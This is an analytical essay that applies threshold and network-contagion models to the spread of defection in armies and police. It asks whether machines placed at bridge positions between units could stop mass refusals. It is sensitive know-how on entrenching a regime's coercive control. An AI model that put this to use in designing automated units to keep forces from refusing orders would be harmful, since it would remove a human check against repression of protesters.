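# Automated Units as Firebreaks Against Defection in Armies and Police

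## How defection spreads through a force, and what a firebreak would be

Members or units of the security forces defect when they refuse orders, desert or change sides. Soldiers and police sent to contain mass uprisings sometimes go over to the other side. In *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, Dworschak (2020) cites the militaries of Egypt and Tunisia, which sided with protesters in 2011, as prime examples. He also cites East Germany in 1989, where large-scale defections followed Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to stand aside.

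Dworschak uses "defection" more narrowly, for soldiers who leave the state's forces and openly rebel against it. He distinguishes this from desertion, where a soldier stays away to avoid danger, and from mutiny, where soldiers collectively confront their superiors while remaining in the ranks. Mutiny requires a group, while a soldier can desert alone, and this difference affects how defection spreads. But all three acts begin with someone in uniform who stops obeying while others look on, and the wider definition covers them all.

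Rulers fear a single refusal less than the cascade it may start, in which each defection leads others to defect. Regimes have tried to prevent cascades by keeping units apart and controlling how soldiers communicate. Some have also used counterbalancing, dividing their forces into rival bodies so that none can seize power alone, though this is mainly aimed at coups.

Automated units might offer another method. These are machines or software systems that do the job of a soldier, officer or dispatcher without a person who could refuse. If they were placed at certain points in a force's network of contacts, they might stop a cascade of defections as a strip of cleared ground stops a forest fire. A regime might then need far fewer of them than it would need to replace all its soldiers. No published study appears to have tested this on a real army or police force. The arguments rest on abstract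 models of networks, the history of regimes that isolated their troops, and experiments with artificial agents.

### Why one refusal depends on others

A soldier who refuses an order alone is easy to punish, and armies punish insubordination harshly. The risk to each participant falls as more soldiers refuse, because a court martial can hardly try a whole division and some of the people who would have to make the arrests may be refusing too. A command that regains control can still single out ringleaders. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) makes the same observation about riots and strikes. The police are less likely to catch any given rioter in a larger riot, and a worker who is one of only a few strikers faces serious consequences.

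Each defection is also evidence about who will win. Soldiers prefer not to fight on the losing side, and when they come to think the government will fall, many would rather join the opposition than be defeated with it. *Loyalty Strategies and Military Defection in Rebellion* (2010) links this effect to how a regime secures obedience. Soldiers whose loyalty depends on individual rewards keep judging whether the regime is strong, so a rebellion can become a self-fulfilling prophecy of collapse. If loyalty is based on ethnic preference instead, a rebellion by the out-group may draw away out-group soldiers while in-group soldiers stay. Some members of a force may therefore hardly respond to how many others defect.

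Threats of punishment do not always prevent desertion. According to a review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo of Theodore McLauchlin's book on desertion, McLauchlin found that combatants judge one another's willingness to fight chiefly from actions that involve risk or sacrifice. Threatening soldiers who have already tried to desert can deter others, but threatening those who have not tried is likely to provoke desertion.

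### Thresholds

Granovetter modeled this dependence on numbers. Each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person does. At the threshold, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks. Someone with a threshold of nine waits for nine others, while someone with a threshold of zero acts without waiting for anyone. To find how far an action spreads, one repeatedly counts the people whose thresholds are met by the current number of participants, until nobody new joins. If *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have joined by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower, then *r*(*t*+1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]. The process stops where *F*(*r*) = *r*.

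His own example is a crowd of a hundred people in a square, but ten soldiers are enough to show the effect. Suppose that they can all see one another and that their thresholds run from 0 to 9. The soldier with a threshold of 0 refuses an order, which is enough to make the soldier with a threshold of 1 defect. Those two are enough for the soldier with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have defected. Now suppose that five soldiers have a threshold of 0 and five a threshold of 9, which gives the same average of 4.5. The first five defect at once, but the others each need to see nine defectors and see only five, so they stay.

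| Thresholds of the ten soldiers | Average threshold | Final number of defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

The third row is a small version of Granovetter's best-known result. Replacing one soldier whose threshold is 1 with one whose threshold is 2 reduces a total collapse to a single refusal. In the last row every soldier is close to defecting, but nobody will go first. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) give the general condition in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. A cascade reaches a whole group only if, for every number *L* from zero up to one less than the size of the group, more than *L* members have thresholds of *L* or lower. In the second row the condition fails at five, because only five soldiers have thresholds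 of five or lower.

So nobody can judge how stable a force is from its average mood. Granovetter modeled a hundred people whose thresholds for joining a riot followed a bell curve around 25. As he widened the spread, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly a hundred at a standard deviation of about 12.2. He admitted that there was no obvious sociological explanation for why such a slight change had so large an effect.

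The sudden stops in Granovetter's model depend largely on people following their thresholds exactly. A soldier with a threshold of 2 never moves after one defection, however long he waits. Macy and Evtushenko replaced this sharp trigger with a probability that rises around the threshold, so that people sometimes act early or fail to act when their threshold is met. With an average error of about three per cent, much of the sensitivity to small gaps between thresholds disappeared. Groups without anyone willing to go first could also start a cascade by accident, which Macy and Evtushenko suggest may explain surprises like the Arab Spring. A firebreak that only removes one link in a chain of thresholds may therefore fail, since a little human inconsistency may be enough to carry people across the gap.

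### Spread through contacts

In the simple model everyone responds to everyone, but soldiers in a real force see their own section, hear about the next company, and know little about a garrison three hundred kilometres away. Granovetter partly accounted for this by letting friends count for more than strangers. A man with a threshold of 50 per cent stays out if 48 people in a crowd of a hundred have rioted. But if he has 20 friends there, 15 of them already rioting, and each friend counts double, he in effect sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and he joins. Friendships could also reduce rioting across the whole crowd. When Granovetter's colleague Douglas Danforth simulated friendships in a crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the riot usually fell short of all hundred people, and under most settings the most frequent outcome was a single rioter.

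Later researchers replaced the crowd in which everyone sees everyone with a network in which each person reacts only to direct contacts. This let them ask which kinds of ties spread which kinds of behaviour. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) distinguishes simple contagions, which need only one contact to spread, from complex contagions, which need reinforcement from two or more separate people. A cold and a football score are both simple contagions, since you can catch the cold or learn the score from one person. In a complex contagion, hearing the same thing repeatedly from one friend is not enough.

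Centola and Macy expect costly, risky or controversial behaviour to spread as a complex contagion, for four reasons. The drawbacks of acting may shrink and the benefits grow as more people take part. A claim becomes more credible when several people confirm it. An act looks more legitimate when several friends have already done it. And people in close company excite one another. All four apply fairly naturally to a soldier deciding whether to refuse an order, and the first is the punishment argument again. News that another company has refused is then a simple contagion, because one phone call can deliver it, but acting on that news would be a complex one.

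Evidence for the distinction comes from other settings. Centola's later handbook chapter, *Complex contagions*, describes work by Bogdan State and Lada Adamic on Facebook. Photographs there spread on average after contact with one person, but a profile picture supporting same-sex marriage, which carried some social risk, spread only after people had seen several others adopt it. *Complex Contagions* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2018) reviews ten years of similar findings from health, innovation, social media and politics, and concludes that any social contagion that is costly, difficult or unfamiliar is likely to be complex. Risking execution is far more dangerous than changing a profile picture, which should, if anything, make people want more reinforcement before defecting, but that is an extrapolation.

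The form of defection probably matters too. Dworschak notes that defections, unlike coups, often happen at the periphery and can be carried out by individuals. A conscript who can slip away at night may need only one example, or none, whereas a company that refuses to fire on a crowd in front of its officers needs many people to move together. *Disaggregating Defection*, a study of security forces facing protest campaigns, similarly starts from the idea that repression, fighting and exit impose different burdens, which shape the kinds of disloyalty that appear. It would therefore be a mistake to assign one threshold to all forms of defection.

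Complex contagions need wider bridges between groups than news does. A bridge is the set of ties joining two otherwise separate groups, and its width is the number of those ties that reinforce one another. Centola and Macy illustrate this with a ring of people, each in contact with the two nearest people on either side. If everyone has a threshold of two, meaning they act once two of their contacts have acted, a cascade that starts in one neighbourhood moves round the ring because the next person along always has two contacts who have already acted. A rumour can also cross the ring through a single tie to someone on the far side, but the cascade can't, because that person has only one contact who has acted. The cascade needs three ties to cross: two to tip the first person on the far side and a third to help that person tip a neighbour. In general, a threshold of *a* contacts on such a ring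 calls for a bridge of *a*(*a*+1)/2 ties, so a threshold of three calls for six.

This result also depends heavily on exact thresholds. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) allows for some randomness in behaviour and finds instead that long ties help threshold-based behaviour spread. A narrow bridge between two garrisons is therefore a weaker barrier than the ring suggests, and how much weaker depends on how often soldiers act on less reassurance than they would normally want.

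### Immune nodes and firebreaks

An immune node is a member of a network that never adopts the spreading behaviour. Granovetter gave people who would not join under any circumstances a threshold of 100 per cent. A firebreak is an immune node, or a cut in ties, placed so that a cascade cannot pass.

The ten soldiers with thresholds from 0 to 9 show how a firebreak could work. If the soldier at 5 is replaced with someone who will never defect, the soldiers at 0 to 4 still defect, which makes five. The next soldier needs six, so the cascade stops and the four soldiers at 6 to 9 stay in the ranks. But this depends on there being exactly one soldier at each threshold. With twenty soldiers, two at each threshold, replacing one of the soldiers at 5 prevents no other defections, because ten have defected by the time the cascade passes threshold 4, and the nine others who can defect then follow.

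Replacing a soldier's contacts with immune members can also have a different effect from cutting his ties to them, depending on whether he responds to the number of contacts who have defected or the share. Centola and Macy distinguish these two kinds of threshold. When people go by shares, contacts who have not acted discourage them from acting; Centola calls such contacts "countervailing influences". Suppose a soldier has four contacts and will defect once half of them have. If immune members replace two of the four, both of the remaining humans must defect before he does. If a commander instead cuts his ties to those two contacts without replacing them, he will defect after only one of the remaining two does, so isolation has made him more likely to defect. If his threshold were a fixed number, two defectors, the replacement and the cut would have the same effect. A network diagram cannot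 show whether a soldier would count a machine among his contacts at all.

A machine could occupy three kinds of place in a force. First, it could replace a soldier within a unit. This removes one person who might have defected and, if the others regard the machine as one of their number, adds a constant example of obedience. Second, it could fill a role between units that would otherwise give soldiers from one a reason to know soldiers from another. This weakens the connection between the units, and their members may barely notice the machine. Third, it could relay messages and orders, as a dispatcher or signals clerk does. A person in that post can refuse to pass on an order to shoot, and can let others know that a unit elsewhere has refused. A machine would do neither unless someone had set it up to, and it could affect what thousands of soldiers hear without any of them treating it as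 a comrade.

### Why the question arises

If machines could do everything that soldiers and police do, their owner would not need anyone's cooperation, and the spread of defection would no longer matter. Before that point, under partial automation, a regime has some machines but still needs people to drive, guard, arrest, repair and command, and those people can refuse. It is disputed whether a limited number of machines could keep individual refusals from growing into a mass defection.

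There are three main views on how much the placement of machines matters. The first is that it matters most, so a few immune machines at the right points could stop a cascade that many more, scattered through the force, would let through. The second is that numbers matter most, because a regime stays vulnerable as long as it needs many people, wherever it puts its machines. The third is that public signals make placement irrelevant. When everyone sees a broadcast or a massacre and knows that others have seen it, the signal reaches the whole force at once, and there is no path for a machine to block.

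## The argument that a few well-placed machines could stop the spread

The claim that placement matters most comes from network theory, and no author is known to have shown that it holds for an army or a police force. Parts of it come from economists' work on how conventions spread, and others from computer scientists' work on halting rumours and malware. The argument is that soldiers mostly know the people in their own unit, so a cascade has to pass between units through the few who know someone outside. Defection is dangerous, so most soldiers want to see more than one other person do it first. Replacing one of the soldiers who link two units with a machine could therefore leave the next unit with too little reinforcement to follow, even though everyone else in the force remained free to defect.

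### A line of units

Suppose a force consists of units of 20 soldiers, with the units arranged in a line. Everyone in a unit knows everyone else in it. Soldiers 19 and 20 of each unit also both know soldiers 1 and 2 of the next, and there are no other contacts between units. Each soldier defects once two of his contacts have.

When unit 1 defects, members 1 and 2 of unit 2 each know two defectors, so they defect too. Everyone else in unit 2 knows both of them, so the rest of the unit follows, including members 19 and 20, whose defection spreads to unit 3 in the same way. Defection continues to the end of the line, however long it is.

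Suppose a machine replaces one soldier in unit 2. If it replaces number 1, number 2 still defects, but the other 18 soldiers each see only one defector and stay. If it replaces number 19, the rest of unit 2 defects, but the soldiers at the front of unit 3 see only number 20 defect, and the cascade ends there. If it replaces any soldier from number 3 to number 18, it makes no difference to later units.

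| Machine's position in unit 2 | Human defectors in unit 2 | Does unit 3 defect? |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | 20 of 20 | Yes |
| 1 or 2 | 1 of 19 | No |
| 3 to 18 | 19 of 19 | Yes |
| 19 or 20 | 19 of 19 | No |

This fits the rule for bridges on a ring, where a bridge needs three ties when the threshold is two contacts. The bridge between two of these units has four ties, one more than it needs, so the cascade can still cross if any single tie is cut. A machine in a bridge position removes two ties, which leaves fewer than the three the cascade needs.

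Someone who put machines into unit 2 without knowing who had contacts outside would need many more of them. If *k* machines go in at random, the chance that they miss all four bridge positions is the number of ways to choose four positions from the remaining 20 − *k*, divided by 4,845, the number of ways to choose four from all 20. One machine has a 20 per cent chance of landing on a bridge position. The chance of filling at least one is about 51 per cent with three machines, 90 per cent with eight and 93 per cent with nine. Nearly half the unit would have to be machines to have fair confidence of matching the effect of one machine in the right place.

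That comparison slightly overstates the value of placement because it looks at a single unit. If every unit in a long line instead had one machine in a random position, each unit would have a one in five chance of stopping the cascade. The cascade would pass through four units on average before a machine stopped it, and would get through ten in a row about 11 per cent of the time. Randomly placed machines would therefore still stop it eventually, but after more units had defected.

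If every unit has a machine at position 1, so that machines make up one in twenty of the force, an outbreak that begins in one unit reaches only one soldier outside it. But the arrangement can fail when outbreaks begin in several units at once. If the units on both sides of a third unit defect, number 2 of the middle unit defects because of the unit in front. Numbers 19 and 20 then each see two defectors, number 2 and one from the unit behind, so they defect and the rest of the unit follows.

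### The condition for a cascade to stop

The example is a case of a general result in Morris (2000). *Contagion* studies large populations in which each person chooses between two actions and takes up the new one once at least a share *q* of their contacts have done so. If all soldiers have the same *q* and nobody who defects returns, a cascade stops before reaching everyone exactly when the soldiers it has not reached include a group whose members each have more than 1 − *q* of their contacts inside the group.

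If such a group exists and none of its members has yet defected, less than a share *q* of each member's contacts are outside it, so nobody inside would reach his threshold even if everyone outside defected. Conversely, when a cascade stops, each person who has not defected has less than a share *q* of defectors among his contacts, or he would have joined them. More than 1 − *q* of his contacts must therefore also have held out, so the holdouts form such a group.

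Morris proved his version for an infinite population to simplify the analysis, and noted that similar results could be proved for large finite populations. He also let people switch back to the old action, and showed that forbidding this does not change the highest value of *q* at which an action can spread from a few people to everyone.

Immune nodes make such groups easier to form. A human member must have more than 1 − *q* of his contacts inside the group, but a machine can belong without any, because it will not defect whatever its contacts do. It also counts as an inside contact for every soldier connected to it, provided that soldiers treat a machine as a contact. Suppose a soldier has ten contacts, three of them outside his group, and defects once 30 per cent of his contacts have defected. If those three defect, so does he. If a machine replaces one of the three, he has eight reliable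 contacts and stays, and the people inside who were relying on him may stay too.

The best theoretical reason to think that position matters is that a group resists only as well as its most exposed member. Morris describes people standing in a line, each in contact with the person on either side. In a long stretch of that line, the person at each end has only half of his contacts inside the stretch, while everyone else has all of them inside. Whether the stretch resists therefore depends on the two people at its ends. If machines replace those two, every human between them has all his contacts inside the group, and no cascade from outside can get in, whatever the threshold. Two machines are enough for a stretch of any length.

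The same condition applies to the line of units. A soldier at a bridge position has 21 contacts and the others have 19, so with a common threshold of 9 per cent, each soldier defects once two of his contacts have. Without a machine, numbers 1 and 2 of unit 2 have 19 of their 21 contacts, or 90.5 per cent, among those the cascade has not reached. They need more than 91 per cent to stay loyal, so they defect. If a machine replaces number 1, number 2 still defects, but each remaining soldier in the unit has lost only one contact. He still has 18 of 19 or 20 of 21, about 95 per cent, so he stays loyal.

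In this example, a single machine makes the difference only if the share of contacts who must defect before a soldier does is between about 5 and 9.5 per cent. Above that range, the cascade stops at the first bridge without a machine. Below it, one defecting contact is enough to move any soldier, and a single machine cannot stop the spread.

Some of Morris's networks are so thinly connected that firebreaks would rarely be needed. In one, each person knows everyone in his own region and one person in each of the two neighbouring regions. With regions of 20, an action cannot spread from a few people to everyone if *q* is above one in 21. Morris finds a similar limit for a hierarchy in which everyone has one superior and *m* subordinates. A person and everyone below him are connected to the rest of the hierarchy only through his own superior, who is one of his *m* + 1 contacts. So with nine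 subordinates each, the action spreads to everyone only if *q* is 10 per cent or less. An army's organisation chart looks like this hierarchy, but soldiers also have ties to people of their own rank, which the hierarchy leaves out.

Networks whose neighbourhoods overlap let an action spread at much higher thresholds. Morris shows that the highest threshold at which it can spread is never above one half, and approaches one half where people's contacts mostly know one another and ties are fairly uniform. On a square grid where each person knows the four nearest others, this limit is a quarter, and adding the four diagonal neighbours raises it to three eighths. Morris explains that successful spread has to be slow. If an action reaches many new people quickly, they tend not to know one another and so cannot give one another the reinforcement needed to spread it further. Placement therefore matters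 most in forces whose units overlap enough to let defection through, but at few enough points for a machine to close them.

The condition also works when thresholds differ, provided each member's share of contacts inside the group is more than one minus his own threshold, but unequal thresholds weaken a firebreak. With the machine at position 1 and soldier 2 already gone, the other 18 soldiers each see one defector. If any of them needs only one example, he defects, the rest see two, and the unit falls. If one soldier in twenty has such a low threshold, the chance that the 18 include at least one is about 60 per cent. With the machine at position 19, the risk falls to about 10 per cent because only the two soldiers at the front of the next unit see a defector, but by then the machine's own unit has been lost.

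### Why news crosses where defection stops

News needs only one contact to spread, so the machine at position 1 does not stop it. The person at position 2 hears it from unit 1 and tells everyone else. To keep news from reaching the next unit, machines must fill both of a unit's front positions or both of its rear ones. Nine machines placed at random in a unit would stop news about 35 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for defection.

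If the bridge is a block with *w* people on each side who all know one another, and each person needs *a* defecting contacts before defecting, closing it takes *w* − *a* + 1 machines on one side, as long as *a* is no larger than *w*. With five people on each side, stopping news takes five machines. Stopping defection takes four if each person needs two defecting contacts, and two if each needs four. The more reassurance soldiers want, the fewer machines it takes, and one is enough when they want as many defecting contacts as there are people on each side.

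The argument relies mostly on the nature of defection. Because defecting is risky, soldiers hesitate to act without company, so the links that could carry a mutiny from one unit to another are easily broken. A regime could stop soldiers from joining a mutiny by thinning out a minority of the routes between units, whereas it would have to close nearly all of them to stop soldiers from learning of it.

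This argument could be weaker if exposure to defection accumulates over time. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) describes a model in which people add up their exposure over a window of recent contacts. It covers the whole range from disease-like spread to spread that needs many reinforcing contacts. The line-of-units model leaves out this accumulation. If soldiers did add up what they had seen over days or weeks, one defector across the bridge who kept in touch might eventually have the effect of two, and a machine that halved the bridge would only delay the cascade. Nobody has measured which model fits soldiers better.

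### Finding the right places

The bridges in a line of units are easy to see, but real networks of contacts are tangled, and someone has to work out which nodes matter. In *Finding Critical Nodes for Inhibiting Diffusion of Complex Contagions in Social Networks*, Kuhlman, Kumar and colleagues (2010) studied which small set of nodes to remove so that a complex contagion, such as a rumour, a fad or mob behaviour, spreads as little as possible. When each node adopts a behaviour after a set number of its contacts have done so, removing a node has the same effect as making it immune.

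Kuhlman and colleagues proved that finding the best placement is very hard in general. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a placement within any fixed multiple of the best one in every network, whether that multiple is two or a million. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, since equality would make a huge family of apparently intractable problems easy.

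Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2022) found a similar obstacle in a related problem in *Finding Nontrivial Minimum Fixed Points in Discrete Dynamical Systems*. In their model, people drop a behaviour when too few of their contacts share it, and the task is to find the smallest non-empty group of adopters that could sustain itself. Even approximating the answer is intractable in general. The size of this group is one measure of how well a network resists a contagion, so judging a network's resistance can be as hard as improving it.

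Results like these concern the worst case, so they weaken the argument for placement less than one might expect. Someone placing firebreaks needs only a good set, not the best one, and networks made of distinct units are much simpler than the contrived ones used in proofs of hardness. Kuhlman and colleagues also devised heuristics, quick rules that usually work but come with no guarantee. These performed well on networks from three websites: the review site Epinions, Wikipedia and the technology forum Slashdot. In further tests on the same networks, they did significantly better than five other known methods. All of this assumes a complete map of who is in contact with whom, which a website keeps automatically but an army does not.

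Later work by Bao, Hancock and colleagues, *Using Dominating Sets to Block Contagions in Social Networks* (2022), gives a better sense of how many nodes a good heuristic needs to block. They chose the nodes from dominating sets, which are groups such that everyone in the network is either in the group or in direct contact with someone who is. They ranked these nodes by how many people each covered, then gave the top ones thresholds so high that those nodes would never adopt. They ran the contagions on a network of email at the energy company Enron, with 33,696 people, and a network of collaborations among astrophysicists, with 17,903. Each outbreak began with a person and all of his contacts, because a connected cluster spreads a complex contagion more readily than scattered individuals and is harder to contain.

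Ten blocking nodes were too few to affect the spread through the Enron network at any threshold. With 5,000 blocking nodes, about 15 per cent of the people in the network, the choice of nodes made a clear difference. Covering people through direct contacts worked better than covering them through contacts up to three steps away, and giving each person several blocking contacts worked better still. Contagions with higher thresholds generally reached fewer people, with or without blocking.

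The failure of ten blockers counts against the strongest version of the claim, that a handful of machines could protect a whole force. Bao and colleagues used a single list of blocking nodes for every possible outbreak, and anyone who installs machines before knowing where a mutiny will begin has to do the same. But an email network of this kind includes people with more than a thousand contacts and has no clean boundaries between its groups. If a force consisted of separate units joined by a few people, far fewer machines might be enough, as the line of units suggests. The simulations don't show whether a force is more like the email network or the line of units.

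Bao and colleagues sort blocking methods into five classes. One of them, community segregation, is close to a firebreak because it removes nodes or ties on the boundaries between communities to stop a contagion passing from one to the next. Their own method spreads blockers across the network to reach as many people as possible, without looking for boundaries.

### Hubs and bridges

The usual advice for controlling a disease is to immunise hubs, the people with the most contacts. *Containing Viral Spread on Sparse Random Graphs* (2013) describes this as an effective way to slow epidemics in scale-free networks, where a few nodes have very many ties and most have few. The same approach significantly slows malware. Morone and Makse (2015) take the idea furthest in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, arguing that a small fraction of a network's nodes holds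 it together and that immunising those nodes would prevent a large-scale epidemic. Their result is probably the closest in the literature to the claim that a few immune nodes can protect everyone, but it concerns contagions that behave like epidemics.

A hub does much less to spread a complex contagion. Suppose that a soldier in the middle of unit 5 also knows one person in each of units 11 to 40. He has 49 contacts, far more than anyone else in the line. When unit 5 hears news, he can pass it to thirty distant units at once, and a machine in his place would slow it considerably. When unit 5 defects, each of his distant friends sees only one defector and does not join. Replacing him with a machine therefore does nothing to stop the cascade moving along the line. Replacing number 1 of unit 6 does stop it, although number 1 has fewer than half as many contacts. The hub's ties would matter if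 one of them reached a unit with a firebreak and supplied the second defector there, and extra ties of that sort are the main threat to the example.

Whether a hub defects early or late depends on whether people act once a fixed number of their contacts have acted or once a certain share have. *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) explains that hubs easily reach a fixed number because they have so many contacts, but that having so many contacts makes a share hard to reach. If people respond to a number, a hub therefore tends to defect early, and he is worth replacing with a machine wherever his contacts also know other defectors. If they respond to a share, he tends to defect late, if at all, so the machine replaces someone who was already slowing the spread.

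Hubs, however, are easy to find. The *Atlas* describes a method of picking people at random, asking each to name a friend, and immunising the friends. Popular people have more friends who might name them, so this tends to find hubs without a map of the network. It would hardly help to find bridges. In the line of units, a random contact of a random soldier is at a bridge position about 21.6 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for a soldier picked at random. The places where a machine would do most against a complex contagion are therefore also harder to identify than the places that matter for a disease.

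Blocking hubs, the people with the most contacts, is sometimes the better choice. Bao and colleagues compared it with their own method, which uses dominating sets. In the comparisons they plotted, dominating sets did better when there were few blocking nodes and hubs did better when there were many. One of those comparisons used a threshold of two contacts, so blocking hubs can be worthwhile even against a complex contagion if enough of them can be replaced. That makes sense in a network where hubs share many contacts, since two hubs who know the same person can together supply the reinforcement he needs.

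*Topological measures for identifying and predicting the spread of complex contagions* proposes "complex centrality", a measure of a person's importance in a network based on the length of the paths that a reinforced behaviour can travel. The study compares it with standard measures, including number of contacts, in 74 social networks of American adolescents. Complex centrality is meant to find the best people to start a behaviour with, and the best places to stop one may be different.

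In *Containment of Rumor Spread in Complex Social Networks*, Yang, Li and Giua (2019) simulated rumours under a threshold model on four networks. Their heuristic, based on how the rumour spreads, placed correct information close to the rumour's sources. It did better than one that chose nodes by PageRank, a score based on how many other nodes point to a node and how important those are. On two common types of network, it matched a step-by-step search while running about a thousand times faster. But Yang and colleagues gave their method the rumour's starting points, and they countered the rumour with a message that could itself spread. A machine already fixed in a bridge position has neither advantage, because it is placed before anyone knows where the first refusal will come from and it persuades nobody to stay.

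## The argument that numbers matter more than placement

Placement looks powerful in the line of units partly because every contact is known in advance. Anyone who thinks numbers matter more can object that a regime does not know its soldiers' friendships, cannot know who will defect first, and may act too late. Even if machines contain a mutiny, the regime still loses the people who mutinied. No author is known to have combined these points in an argument about an army or a police force, and most of the models behind them are about other subjects.

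### A friendship nobody knew about

Suppose again that a machine fills the first position in unit 2 and that unit 1 has defected. Number 2 defects, and the other 18 soldiers each see one defector and stay. Now suppose number 10 of unit 2 is still in touch with a friend from training, number 7 of unit 1. Number 10 sees two defectors, number 2 and his friend, so he defects too. Everyone else in unit 2 then sees two defectors, and the cascade continues to unit 3 as if there were no machine.

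A friendship between any of those 18 soldiers and any of the 20 members of unit 1 would have the same effect, and there are 360 possible friendships. If each had a one in 500 chance of existing, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one would be about 51 per cent. At one in 1,000, it would be about 30 per cent. An organisation chart would not show these ties, which could be between cousins, school friends or people who once shared a barracks.

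Defenders of placement can answer by adding a second machine, so that machines fill both front positions of unit 2. For defection to spread, one soldier in unit 2 must then have two friends in unit 1, and another must have one friend in unit 1 to follow him. If each unknown friendship has a one in 500 chance, the chance of three in this pattern is below 1 per cent. This reply works if friendships are independent, but they may well cluster. A soldier who transferred from unit 1 last year might know half of it, and once he defects, a single friendship between unit 1 and another member of unit 2 is enough to make the rest defect. The second machine also doubles the share of machines in the force, from one in twenty to one in ten.

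An unknown friendship can also let a mutiny spread in one direction only. With one machine in unit 2 and a friendship between numbers 10 and 7, as before, a mutiny that starts in unit 3 makes all the humans in unit 2 defect. In unit 1, numbers 19 and 20 see only number 2 defect, and number 7 sees only number 10 defect. Nobody there sees two defectors, so unit 1 stays loyal, even though the same ties let a mutiny that starts in unit 1 spread out of it.

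Tschofenig and Guilbeault (2025), in *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion*, find that most paths of complex contagion are one-way like this, even when every tie is mutual. They started contagions from many groups on each network, traced which people and ties had contributed to each adoption, and compared how much each tie mattered in its two directions. The higher the threshold, the less the two directions matched. This held on artificial networks, friendship networks from 86 American schools and household networks in 43 Indian villages. Ties between distant parts of a network were the most lopsided, and moving a single tie could close a bridge in one direction while leaving it open in the other.

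Someone with a nearly complete map of the network could still misjudge where a cascade would go. Tschofenig and Guilbeault cite earlier work on using the immediate surroundings of the people who start a complex contagion to predict how far it will spread. That problem is intractable in general, as is Kuhlman and colleagues' problem of finding the best blocking nodes.

But Tschofenig and Guilbeault also offer a method that could help with placement. It ranks people and ties by how often they contribute to spread, averaged over many possible starting groups, and the rankings stabilize after a manageable number of simulations. Given a map of the network and some idea of people's thresholds, it would show which positions usually matter most. Placement based on these averages may still fail, though, against the particular group that starts a mutiny.

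### Soldiers who do not wait for a second example

Even with a perfect map, the machine at position 1 protects unit 2 only if 18 soldiers who each see one defector all wait for a second. Dean Eckles and colleagues, in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, study what happens when some people don't wait. They start with a ring of *n* people, each tied to the four nearest, then keep the ties between immediate neighbours and replace the others with ties to people chosen at random. If everyone waited for two adopting contacts, the behaviour would not reach everyone on the rewired ring. But if people with one adopting contact adopt anyway in each round with a small probability that is well above 1/√*n*, the behaviour spreads faster on the rewired ring than on the original.

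The early adopters slowly lengthen a stretch of the ring in which everyone has adopted. Once the stretch is long enough, two of its random ties are likely to end at the same distant person. He then has the two examples he needs to adopt, and the behaviour starts spreading from there too. In a simulation with 1,000 people, Eckles and colleagues found that the behaviour spread faster on the rewired ring once the probability of acting early passed about 0.74 per cent.

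Eckles and colleagues also ran simulations on five sets of real social networks, including those of 175 Chinese villages, with the probability of acting on one example set at 5 per cent. In every set, rewiring a tenth of the ties at random shortened the average time the behaviour took to reach 90 per cent of people. Real people seem to act on single examples fairly often. In the studies of real adoption that Eckles and colleagues reviewed, each further adopting contact after the first raised the rate of adoption by less than a factor of five, whereas a strict threshold would imply a jump from zero to certainty.

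This is a problem for a firebreak that leaves many soldiers needing only one more example to defect. If each of the 18 has a 1 per cent chance per round of defecting without another example, the chance that at least one does so in any given round is 17 per cent, and unit 2 lasts about six rounds on average. At 0.1 per cent it lasts about 56 rounds. The machine delays defection, but how long depends on a probability that nobody has measured for soldiers.

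Filling both front positions helps here too, since nobody in unit 2 then has a contact who has defected. With one unknown friendship added, number 10 is the only soldier who sees a defector. With a 1 per cent chance of defecting each round, he holds out for a hundred rounds on average, and the rest of the unit holds out for about six more. Whether that is long enough depends on how much time a round represents, such as an hour or a month.

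Eckles and colleagues' own results limit how far the objection goes. Rewiring slows the spread of the behaviour when people almost never act early. It also slows the spread when only a few ties are rewired and people act early only on the example of an immediate neighbour, because rewiring opens gaps in the ring before there are enough long ties to make up for them. Their result also requires that people who act early mostly keep to their decision. Centola and Macy's earlier simulations gave thresholds some randomness but let people change their minds at every step, and long ties remained weak. The objection is therefore stronger for desertion, which a soldier cannot easily reverse, than for a brief refusal, which gives his friends little time to follow him.

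An unknown friendship can even make a soldier less likely to defect if he responds to the share of his contacts who have defected. Eckles and colleagues note that under such thresholds, new ties can be placed to impede spread. Suppose number 10 has a threshold of 9 per cent and 20 contacts, including his friend in unit 1. Two defectors make 10 per cent, so he defects. If he also had three friends in units that had stayed loyal, two defectors out of 23 would be 8.7 per cent, and he would stay.

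### Protection against any starting group

Anyone who installs machines in advance must also guess where a mutiny will begin, unless they make sure that no group of a given size could set off a cascade, wherever its members serve. In *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades*, Piper Harris and Chad Topaz give the exact condition that rules out such a group. They wrote it for the spread of wrongdoing through institutions such as courts, police departments and companies, but the mathematics applies to any behaviour that people adopt under pressure from others and then continue.

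Each person *i* has a threshold *θ*(*i*) and follows once the total influence of colleagues who have taken up the behaviour reaches it. Some colleagues can influence *i* more than others. Let *T*ₖ(*i*) be the sum of the *k* strongest influences on *i*. No group of *k* or fewer people can start a cascade if and only if *T*ₖ(*i*) is less than *θ*(*i*) for every member. If this condition holds, no such group can move anyone in the first round, so nothing changes in later rounds. If it fails for someone, the *k* people who influence him most would bring him over.

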